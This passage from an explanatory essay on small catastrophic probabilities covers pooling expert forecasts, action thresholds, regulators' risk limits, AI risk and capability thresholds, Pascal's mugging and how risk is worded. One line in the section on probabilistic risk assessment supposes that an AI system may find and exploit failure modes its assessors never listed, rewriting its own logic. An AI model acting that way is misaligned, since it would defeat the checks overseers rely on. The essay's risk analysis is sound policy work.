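The mean depends mostly on the highest answer. It suits a decision-maker who has to act now, unless the 60% came from someone who misread the question. The median is less affected by such mistakes, but it ignores how far the other answers are from the middle.

The geometric mean of odds is the only one of the three rules whose result changes much when the lowest answer falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. This sensitivity is a problem because the test with "1 in X" suggests that people's very small probabilities depend heavily on the answer format. A single answer of 0% would make the result zero, whatever the other four experts thought. At least one in twenty of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered 0% or very close to it, so an analyst would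 have to decide what they meant before using this rule.

Its main advantage is that when new evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor, we get the same estimate whether we combine the answers before or after the update. If all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the pooled odds also double, and the estimate rises from 3.7% to 7.2%. With the ordinary mean, the order matters, because doubling the odds of 15.2% gives 26.4%, but the mean of the five updated answers is 21.0%.

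No rule for combining estimates can turn a deep disagreement into a consensus. Combining the 20% and 0.12% from the project by Rosenberg and colleagues gives 10.1% with the ordinary mean and 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds, and neither result describes what either group believed. The 10.1% is also close to the median estimates from the AI researchers and from the language models, although the estimates behind the three figures are spread very differently.

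An average of experts' probabilities leaves out the experts who decline to give one, so a report should also state how many declined. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI-caused extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and another group said too little is known to give an estimate.

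For the 2024 survey, a fair short report would give the median (10%), the range of the middle half of answers (1% to 25%), the mean (18%), the wording of the question and the response rate. Publishing the individual answers also helps, because readers who prefer another way of combining them can then apply it themselves. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a report in which Tom Adamczewski did something similar for the 2023 survey, releasing code that anyone can use to analyse the data.

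## Deciding whether a low probability warrants action

Two people can agree that a catastrophe has a 0.3% chance of happening next year and still disagree about whether to act. The decision also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, what a precaution costs and how much of the risk it removes.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe in a given year if nobody takes the precaution, and L the loss if it happens. The precaution costs C a year and removes a fraction r of the risk. Without it, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss and the cost add up to (1 − r)pL + C. The precaution is worth taking when this total is less than pL, which means that

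p > C/(rL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost.

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, developed the same idea for doctors who have to decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents their model, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. For a precaution against catastrophe, H is the cost C of taking it when no catastrophe was coming, and B is the average net saving, rL − C, when one was. Substituting these values gives C/(rL) again.

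Suppose a disease kills 20% of untreated patients. A drug halves that rate but kills 1% of everyone who takes it. For someone who has the disease, the drug lowers the risk of dying from it by 10 percentage points, so a doctor should prescribe it if the chance of disease is above 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%. For a patient who considers a death from the drug twice as bad as a death from the disease, the threshold is 20%.

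Doctors can also order a test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing is worthwhile only between the two. Similarly, a government might pay for more trials of AI models before deciding on an expensive precaution, but only if the results could change the decision.

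The formula gives the wrong answer if p and L refer to different events. Someone who multiplies the chance of superintelligence by the loss from extinction has assumed that superintelligence always causes extinction. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about the opposite error. A doctor who uses the probability of a new blood clot as p, and also discounts the harm by that probability, counts it twice and will treat too few patients.

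The p in the formula is also the risk *without* the precaution, which published forecasts usually don't estimate. A reader commenting on an essay by Hanania pointed out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to restrict AI. These forecasters' low estimates would then be a poor argument against restricting it.

### When a raised risk changes the decision

Suppose an epidemic would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per death, roughly the value that US agencies put on preventing one, the loss would be $1 trillion. Suppose also that a precaution would halve the risk. The table compares three possible costs of the precaution with the biology experts' median estimates of the risk, which were 0.3% as things stood and 1.5% if AI matched a top virology team.

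| Cost per year | Action threshold | At a risk of 0.3% | At a risk of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2% | Worth taking | Worth taking |
| $3 billion | 0.6% | Not worth taking | Worth taking |
| $10 billion | 2% | Not worth taking | Not worth taking |

A higher probability estimate changes the decision only if the threshold for acting lies between the old estimate and the new one. If a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in losses and has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $3 billion a year, so halving the risk is worth $1.5 billion a year. At 1.5%, halving it is worth $7.5 billion a year. Raising the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% therefore changes the decision only if the precaution costs between $1.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year.

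It therefore makes sense to work out the threshold before arguing about the estimate. The $1 billion precaution breaks even at 0.2%, so it is worthwhile at either 0.3% or 1.5%, and nobody needs to settle whether o3's test score justified moving from one to the other. The difference between 0.3% and the 0.2% that the later panel gave after seeing the laboratory trial would matter much more. Another of Hanania's readers thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, which is correct for any policy whose threshold is below 2%.

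The value of r can be as uncertain as p. In the biological survey, safeguards and DNA-order screening were associated with a fall in the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 68%. Using 68% for r, the threshold for a $3 billion precaution is 0.44%. If the safeguards caused only half of that reduction, the threshold is 0.88%.

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also expected fairly modest benefits from precautions. They estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, and a more than 10% chance with "pragmatic mitigations". By these estimates, the mitigations would remove at most about 53% of the risk.

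### What moves the threshold

Some features of a catastrophe, such as irreversibility, justify acting at a lower probability than a simple comparison of costs would suggest. A government can drop a precaution it regrets and lose only what it has already spent, but nobody can reverse human extinction. L should therefore include everything people would have gone on to do and enjoy, as well as the immediate damage. This can make L so large that almost any probability exceeds the threshold, which is a problem for arguments about extremely small probabilities.

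For ordinary hazards, a regulator can also start with light rules and tighten them after the first accident. This approach fails if the first accident leaves nobody able to apply the lesson, so the precautions have to be in place beforehand.

Repeated exposure also lowers the threshold for action when the precaution lasts. Suppose that one payment of $10 billion halves the epidemic risk for 30 years. At a risk of 0.3% a year, it saves $1.5 billion in expected losses in the first year, which is less than it costs, but about $45 billion over the 30 years if we don't discount later years. The payment is worth making if the risk is above about 0.07% a year.

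Regulators also allow less risk for people who did not choose it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, allows workers a yearly risk of death ten times as high as it allows for members of the public exposed to an imposed risk. Hardly anyone who would die in an AI catastrophe works for an AI company or had any say in what it built.

Other considerations raise the threshold, because C should also include the benefits that people give up and any new risks that the precaution creates. Suppose the $1 billion precaution also delays medical research worth $1.5 billion a year, and has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a separate loss of $500 billion, perhaps because a less careful developer takes the lead. The delay and the $0.5 billion expected loss bring the total cost to $3 billion, which raises the threshold from 0.2% to 0.6%. A 0.3% risk no longer justifies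 the precaution.

### Rules that ignore the probability

For AI catastrophe, p is probably the formula's weakest input. In the later biological survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. In the $1 trillion example, the low end of that range would justify spending $25 million a year and the high end $5 billion. A decision-maker who gets such a range from well-informed people may prefer a rule that doesn't require a probability. Under the maximin rule, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The precautionary principle is looser, and in its common form holds that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying protection against serious harm.

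Such rules are most convincing when nobody can defend a particular probability, the worst outcome is permanent and the precaution is cheap. The money wasted if the precaution proves unnecessary is then small compared with the loss it could prevent. Aircraft designers follow a rule of this kind. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, they must assume that any single component can fail during any flight, however improbable the failure, and ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. They can do this at an affordable cost, for instance by adding a second hydraulic system.

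In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE explains how it makes decisions as a regulator. It believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely. But it also reports the criticism that rules with fixed limits often lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, and so to overestimate risks, alarm the public and spend too much on small improvements.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In most decisions, every option carries risks, so a strong precautionary principle forbids the precaution along with the thing it is meant to prevent. Sunstein still defended a narrower principle, based on worst-case thinking, for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also consider the precautions' costs and the new risks they create.

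This objection is serious for proposals to pause AI development. The worst outcome of continuing is that AI kills everyone. But an opponent can reply that the worst outcome of a pause is a pandemic that more advanced AI would have stopped, or a secret project run by people who care less about safety. If extinction is possible under both options, maximin doesn't favor either, and we have to ask which is more likely to lead to it. By contrast, it is hard to see how screening DNA orders could end in disaster, so a worst-case rule clearly favors screening. Worst-case rules therefore work well as an argument for cheap, narrow precautions but poorly as a way to settle the largest disputes.

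### The limits regulators set

Regulators of other dangerous industries often state in numbers how much risk they will accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it normally asks only for precautions that are reasonably practicable. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk in return for its benefits, but those responsible must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), this usually means reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

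HSE's framework combines a fixed limit with a comparison of costs and benefits that deliberately favours safety. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, uses the same approach. It treats a risk to the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, a failure at that limit has about a 10% chance of happening during those hours. The FAA intends such numbers to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it.

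Limits on probability become stricter as the possible harm grows. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes European rules for a new class of vertical take-off aircraft, under which minor failures may occur once in 1,000 flight-hours and catastrophic ones once in a billion. For industrial sites, HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its probability is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to be just tolerable.

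Regulators agree much less about larger accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations.

If HSE's limit fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, it would be 1 in 10 million a year for an accident that kills 100,000 people. The biology experts' baseline of 0.3% is 30,000 times higher. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because HSE's limit is for one industrial site and the 0.3% covers every human-caused epidemic in the world. HSE also warns that its criterion may not be valid for other kinds of disaster. But even a thousand sites, all at the limit, would have a combined risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the baseline is 30 times higher than that.

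Extinction risk can be compared with the limits for individuals, because each person's chance of dying in an event that kills everyone is the chance that the event happens. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade averages over 1% a year, at least 100 times HSE's limit for the public. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk at only 0.38% by 2100, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is within the limit but about 50 times the level that counts as broadly acceptable. By HSE's standards, AI developers would have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable even if the superforecasters' estimate is right.

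HSE stresses that its figures are guidelines and says its upper limits "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. At the turn of the century, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work each year. Applying the limits also requires a reasonably good estimate of the risk, which is much easier to make for a building site than for an AI model.

### Proposals for AI

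Koessler and colleagues proposed similar limits for AI. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, a company might not be allowed to release a model that adds more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. Where AI adds to an existing danger, they recommend limiting the absolute rather than the relative increase in risk, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

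A capability threshold defines what a model must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards or stop. In the notation used earlier, it specifies the condition C but not P(E|C), the probability of catastrophe once a model has the capability.

Koessler and colleagues think companies should use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how an AI system could cause harm, and then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. It would then use those capabilities as its day-to-day thresholds.

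The biological forecasts show how this might work. Suppose a company may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a major epidemic. After the laboratory trial, the later panel's median estimate of that risk was 0.2%. The median was 0.7% under the assumption that 25% of novices would succeed with a newer model and 5% without one. If the risk rises in a straight line between these estimates, a gain of 20 percentage points in laboratory success adds 0.5 points of risk, so the company reaches its limit at a gain of 4 points.

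A gain that small is hard to detect. A trial would need more than 600 people in each group to have a good chance of telling a 9% success rate from a 5% one, and the trial by Hong and colleagues had about 77. A strict limit on risk can therefore imply a capability threshold that nobody can test for in practice. The company would have to set a lower threshold on some quicker test and accept false alarms.

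Probabilistic risk assessment is a more systematic way to model the harm. Engineers developed it for spacecraft and nuclear plants. They list the ways an accident could start, trace the failures that would follow, and combine their probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which assessors trace paths from a system's abilities to harms in society. For each path, assessors record the evidence and assumptions, and place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

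A broad range is enough for many decisions. If the risk in the $1 trillion example is between 0.1% and 1%, a precaution costing $100 million a year is clearly worthwhile, because its threshold is 0.02%. The threshold for the $1 billion precaution is 0.2%, which falls within the range, so the assessors would have to narrow the range to decide.

The method works less well for AI than for a power grid, which engineers can divide into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that. Wisakanto and colleagues also point out that an AI system may discover and exploit ways of failing that its assessors never listed, comparing it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The probabilities in such an assessment still come largely from expert judgement, so they have all the problems of elicitation and of chained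 estimates.

The European Union's guidance for AI companies includes a weaker version of these ideas. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, and to go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess the model, and restrict or withhold it as necessary. They must also leave a safety margin in case, for example, the model improves after the assessment or users get around its safeguards.

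The Code does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable but has to define its criteria in advance, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code requires risk tiers based on capabilities, and these tiers may also include risk estimates. An estimate can be a word such as "moderate". The Code mentions the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, but uses it only to say that companies should consider where current trends in AI are heading when they identify risks.

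### Why developers set capability thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable without safeguards. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimated risk or other factors, and most have chosen capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of zero on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. That framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which models may pose a heightened risk of "severe harm", but it doesn't define that harm or give its probability.

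The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can measure capabilities. A company can find out within weeks whether a model passes a virology test, but experts disagree by orders of magnitude about how likely an epidemic is. A company that must stay below a maximum probability also has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes this easy. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors, each of whom judges one step of an attack without seeing the total. This makes manipulation harder, but each assessor must still assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

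The main argument against capability thresholds is that a capability can be a poor guide to risk. o3 passed the virology test, but novices with access to it did no better at the core laboratory tasks. The danger also depends on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can access the model and how well society is prepared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that a particular safeguard is hard to justify when nobody has connected the threshold to a specific harm. A threshold for cyberattacks and one for biological weapons may look equally strict while allowing very different levels of risk.

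A probability limit would make such differences visible, because companies and regulators could express both risks in expected deaths. A company would also have to state how much risk it accepts before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. Koessler and colleagues, however, advise against basing release decisions on risk estimates alone until the estimates become more reliable. This seems right for a precise limit close to the estimate. But when every credible estimate is far above the limit, uncertainty about the exact figure is a weak reason to ignore the limit.

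Risk thresholds can also fail if companies keep changing the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers now judge a model by how much risk it adds compared with their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose each new model may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to a yearly risk that starts at 0.3%. Ten models in a row could each add that much and pass, raising the risk to 1.3%. In the $1 trillion example, a 1.3% risk would justify spending up to $6.5 billion a year on a precaution that halves it. A regulator can prevent this buildup by measuring every increase from one fixed date.

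## When a very small probability can be set aside

The action threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If there is no limit to how bad a loss can be, the threshold can fall below any probability greater than zero. Someone who compares options by expected value alone could then base a decision entirely on an extremely improbable danger, as long as the imagined loss is large enough.

### Pascal's mugging

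The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns this problem into a story. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to bring back much more money the next day. Pascal refuses, because the larger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes that night, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

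Pascal names a probability that the mugger will deliver, and he keeps it the same however much he is offered. He also values every extra happy day as much as the one before. The mugger can therefore always promise enough days to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation. Most people feel that Pascal should have kept his wallet, but philosophers disagree about which step of the reasoning to reject.

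*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable, and that a brewery developing vaccines can't pay its electricity bill. Buying the stranger a pint of the brewery's ale might therefore save humanity. The story is absurd, but even a minute chance that it is true could justify buying the pint if the whole future of humanity is at stake.

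### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Bradley Monton defends this policy in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* because, he argues, people who always maximise expected utility will in some situations almost certainly ruin themselves for nothing.

Supporters of setting aside very small probabilities have never agreed on a cut-off. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes several proposals. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Monton's cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats fifty tails in a row from a fair coin as impossible, though he thinks other people may reasonably choose differently. Any cut-off leaves awkward cases just above it. Pascal's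 probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is below Monton's cut-off, but if Pascal had found the mugger five times as believable, the probability would have reached the cut-off and he could no longer have set it aside.

The result of the policy also depends on how finely people divide up a risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out this century, spread evenly over time. The chance that it happens in any particular hour is about 1 in 9 million, far below Buffon's cut-off. The chance for any one microsecond is below Monton's cut-off too. Someone who applied the policy to each moment separately would ignore the whole 10%.

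*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a way to ignore small probabilities that does not depend on how finely outcomes are divided. It ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end. However, Kosonen points out that this method would probably not let us ignore extinction in the near future, even if it were very unlikely. Some possible futures, such as ones full of suffering, are worse than extinction, and if they are likely enough, extinction is not at the extreme end of the ranking.

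Cut-offs also cause trouble when many people each have a small chance of helping. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and a large number of defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If there are 50,000 systems and each independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. But if every operator followed Buffon's rule, none would use their system and the asteroid would hit.

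### Accepting the long shot

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) takes the opposite position. Fanaticism here is the view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough benefit is better than a modest benefit for certain. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a minute chance of making vast numbers of blissful lives possible in the distant future. A fanatic would choose the research even if its chance of success were 1 in 10^100.

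Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure themselves against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson's main argument is that the alternatives are worse, and a story from Beckstead and Thomas illustrates why. A dying person is certain of one more year of happy life. The devil offers a 99.9% chance of ten years instead, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years, with only a further 0.1% reduction in that probability, and so on. After 50,000 such trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of an extremely long life and will almost certainly die that night.

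Every theory has one of three implications for this sequence. A reckless theory, roughly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism, implies that one should accept every trade. A timid theory implies that one should refuse some trade, even though it offers a vastly greater benefit for a tiny loss of probability. The third kind of theory implies that each trade is an improvement but that the last position is no better than the first, so it rejects the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

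Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has odd consequences, even though it can sound like common sense. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer modifies it to save 10,000, but 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller one by one, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who thinks the original machine is at least as good must say that one of the changes made it worse, though each risked one life to save many times more.

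Another way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be. But then the value of helping people today depends on how close the universe's total value already is to the limit, and therefore on what happened long ago in distant galaxies.

Fanaticism also has problems. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* shows that fanatics who also accept another plausible principle can end up paying $50 to keep something they could have kept for free. She considers the debate inconclusive, but decisions about real risks rarely depend on its outcome, because few real probabilities are anywhere near as low as Pascal's.

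### When the calculation may be wrong

When a risk analysis puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the analysis is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) also accounts for the chance that the analysis is flawed. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the average of the risk if the analysis is sound and the risk if it is flawed, weighted by the probability of each case.

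Suppose the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to the reported one in a billion. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. It would hardly change if the analysis had reported one in a trillion, since nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

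A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers that suggests between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1% to 2% of drug doses in hospitals are wrong, even though the calculations are simple and lives depend on them.

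One reported risk figure for the space shuttle was far too low. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of two or more disasters would have been about one in a million.

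### Colliders and the atmosphere

Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists did not publish a probability for this, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, gave a figure of less than 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. With the same two assumptions about flaws as before, the total risk is still one in ten million. For a disaster that would kill 8 billion people, that means 800 expected deaths.

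A second, independent argument could lower the estimated risk of switching on the collider, while making the 10^-40 even smaller would have almost no effect. Physicists had at least two arguments: the harmless record of cosmic-ray collisions, and the prediction of standard theory that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If each argument independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Multiplying by the 1 in 10,000 gives a risk of one in ten billion. The reduction is smaller if the arguments share assumptions, because one mistake could then undermine both.

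In the 1940s, physicists building the first atomic bombs considered whether an explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller analysed this in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They found that heated air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. They expressed the result as a safety margin, with losses at least about 1.6 times the gains, and gave no probability.

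The often-quoted "three in a million" chance of igniting the atmosphere comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to Buck, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would have accepted, and the calculated risk turned out to be slightly lower. The number was therefore a limit on acceptable risk, reported second-hand years later, though people often repeat it as the scientists' estimate. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later insisted that there had never been any chance of ignition.

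### What this means for estimates about AI

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed makes little difference to a moderate estimate. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a 10% risk becomes 10.001%. The same allowance changes very low estimates much more, and it also lowers very high ones. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves only a 0.01% chance that humanity survives, and the chance of a mistake in his reasoning must be far higher than that.

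In the 2023 project by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics' final median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. If a sceptic with the median estimate accepts a 5% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong and the concerned group is right, their estimate should rise to about 1.1%, roughly nine times as high. A concerned participant who accepts a 5% chance that the sceptics are right would only go from 20% to 19%. The sceptic should make this correction only if the 0.12% doesn't already allow for being wrong, because otherwise they would count that possibility twice.

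### Reasons to set a risk aside

A decision-maker can ignore a risk if its probability stays below the action threshold even assuming the worrying condition holds. For example, the biology experts' estimates of epidemic risk stayed below the threshold for the $10 billion precaution even assuming AI matched the virologists.

Published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high to dismiss in this way. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of extinction. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $10 million, the threshold is 1 in 40 million a year. The superforecasters' estimate, about 1 in 20,000 a year, is 2,000 times higher. Even if the precaution cost $1 trillion a year, the estimate would exceed the threshold, though only by a factor of two. This calculation doesn't rely on astronomical numbers of future people, so the argument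 for precautions against AI doesn't have to be a Pascal's mugging.

Price gives much the same answer to that objection, writing that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He was criticising *Nature*'s editors, who had urged people in an editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI already causes harm. In his view, the worse a possible disaster is, the stronger the case for ignoring it has to be, and the editors hadn't made one. But a mugger can claim a high probability as easily as a low one, so Price's answer works only if the estimates deserve some trust.

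An estimate deserves little trust if it is smaller than the likely error of the method that produced it. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own expected utilities. If the mugger's true chance of delivering were a hundred times lower than Pascal's guess, the deal would only break even, and nobody can tell 1 in 10 quadrillion from 1 in 1,000 quadrillion by introspection. Survey answers of 1% or less about AI have a milder form of this problem, because they depend so much on the answer format. The AI researchers' median of 10% has less of this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor would still set it aside, because they consider all such probabilities too unreliable to guide policy. That is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

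A risk can also reasonably be set aside when no available action would change it, as with the explosion of a distant star. Few people who publish estimates about AI think the risk is beyond anyone's influence. Christiano and Williams both expect the danger to be lower if developers slow down, and the biology experts gave a much lower risk for a world with safeguards. Someone who believes competition makes any slowdown impossible could disagree, but they would also have to rule out safeguards that don't require a slowdown.

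For one person, the effect of acting can be tiny even when the risk is large. Kosonen considers a donor with $10,000. He uses a deliberately cautious 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe over a century and assumes that $1 billion spent on safety would cut that risk by a hundredth. The donation then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 0.8 lives on average, while the same money spent on malaria nets would save about 2.5. If the risk is 1% instead, the AI donation saves eight. At the lower risk, the AI donation is the better choice only if the donor also counts future generations, and a donor following Buffon's rule would ignore so small a probability altogether. The cut-off matters much more for individual donors than for governments, which can act on a much larger share of the risk.

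Finally, a risk may cancel out if equally well-supported risks favor the opposite choice. Pascal could reply that some other stranger is just as likely to reward him for keeping his wallet. Opponents of slowing AI down make a more serious argument of this kind, that advanced AI could prevent pandemics and other disasters. If they are right, forecasters should expect fewer catastrophes from other causes when AI advances rapidly. But the LEAP experts' median forecasts imply about the same risk from other causes under slow and rapid progress.

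## Choosing words and numbers for a small or raised risk

A forecaster who thinks a risk has risen from 0.3% to 1.5% could call it five times as likely, 1.2 percentage points higher, 15 in 1,000, or still very unlikely. All four descriptions are accurate, but experiments show that such differences in wording can change what readers believe and choose. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers usually know the true risk and can compare people's answers with it.

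### Ratio or absolute risk

*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference on a real news story. In March 2019 the BBC News website ran two versions of an article linking mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. In one, eating more than two portions a week lowered the risk by 50%. In the other, roughly 9 in 100 people who ate that much received the diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 who ate less than one portion. The analysis covers 1,093 readers who took a survey linked at the end of the article.

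Some readers of the 50% version had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median answers, 17 and 9 in 100, were almost exactly right because their guesses were too high about as often as they were too low. But 97% of these readers were wrong, and their typical error on the higher risk was 11 percentage points. Readers who had seen the absolute numbers and had to recall them had a typical error of zero.

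The comparison is slightly unfair, because the ratio readers had to infer what the other group only had to remember. But anyone who reads a bare ratio in the news has to make the same inference. Of the 189 ratio readers who gave estimates, 30 even estimated that the risk rises with more mushrooms.

Readers given the absolute numbers did not rate the story as less interesting or harder to understand. Readers given only the ratio rated their comprehension lower if they had to estimate the absolute risks first, perhaps because trying to do so made them notice what they didn't know.

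The readers chose to take part, their average age was 52, and four in five had a degree. The experiment also covered only one story, about a fairly common condition and a falling risk. Farmer and colleagues doubt that the median guess would be as good for a rare disease. Few people have any idea how likely a human-caused epidemic is, so a ratio could leave most of them far off in the same direction.

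*Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication* (Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills, 2004) reports a 1997 telephone survey that tested different ways of describing an increase in a small risk. Interviewers told 952 randomly selected adults in Michigan about a drug that would greatly reduce a friend's chances of a crippling bone disease, and two-thirds said they would recommend it. Interviewers then told some people that the drug would double the friend's risk of breast cancer, and others that it would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The share recommending the drug fell by more than two-thirds among those who heard "double", and by less among those who heard the numbers.

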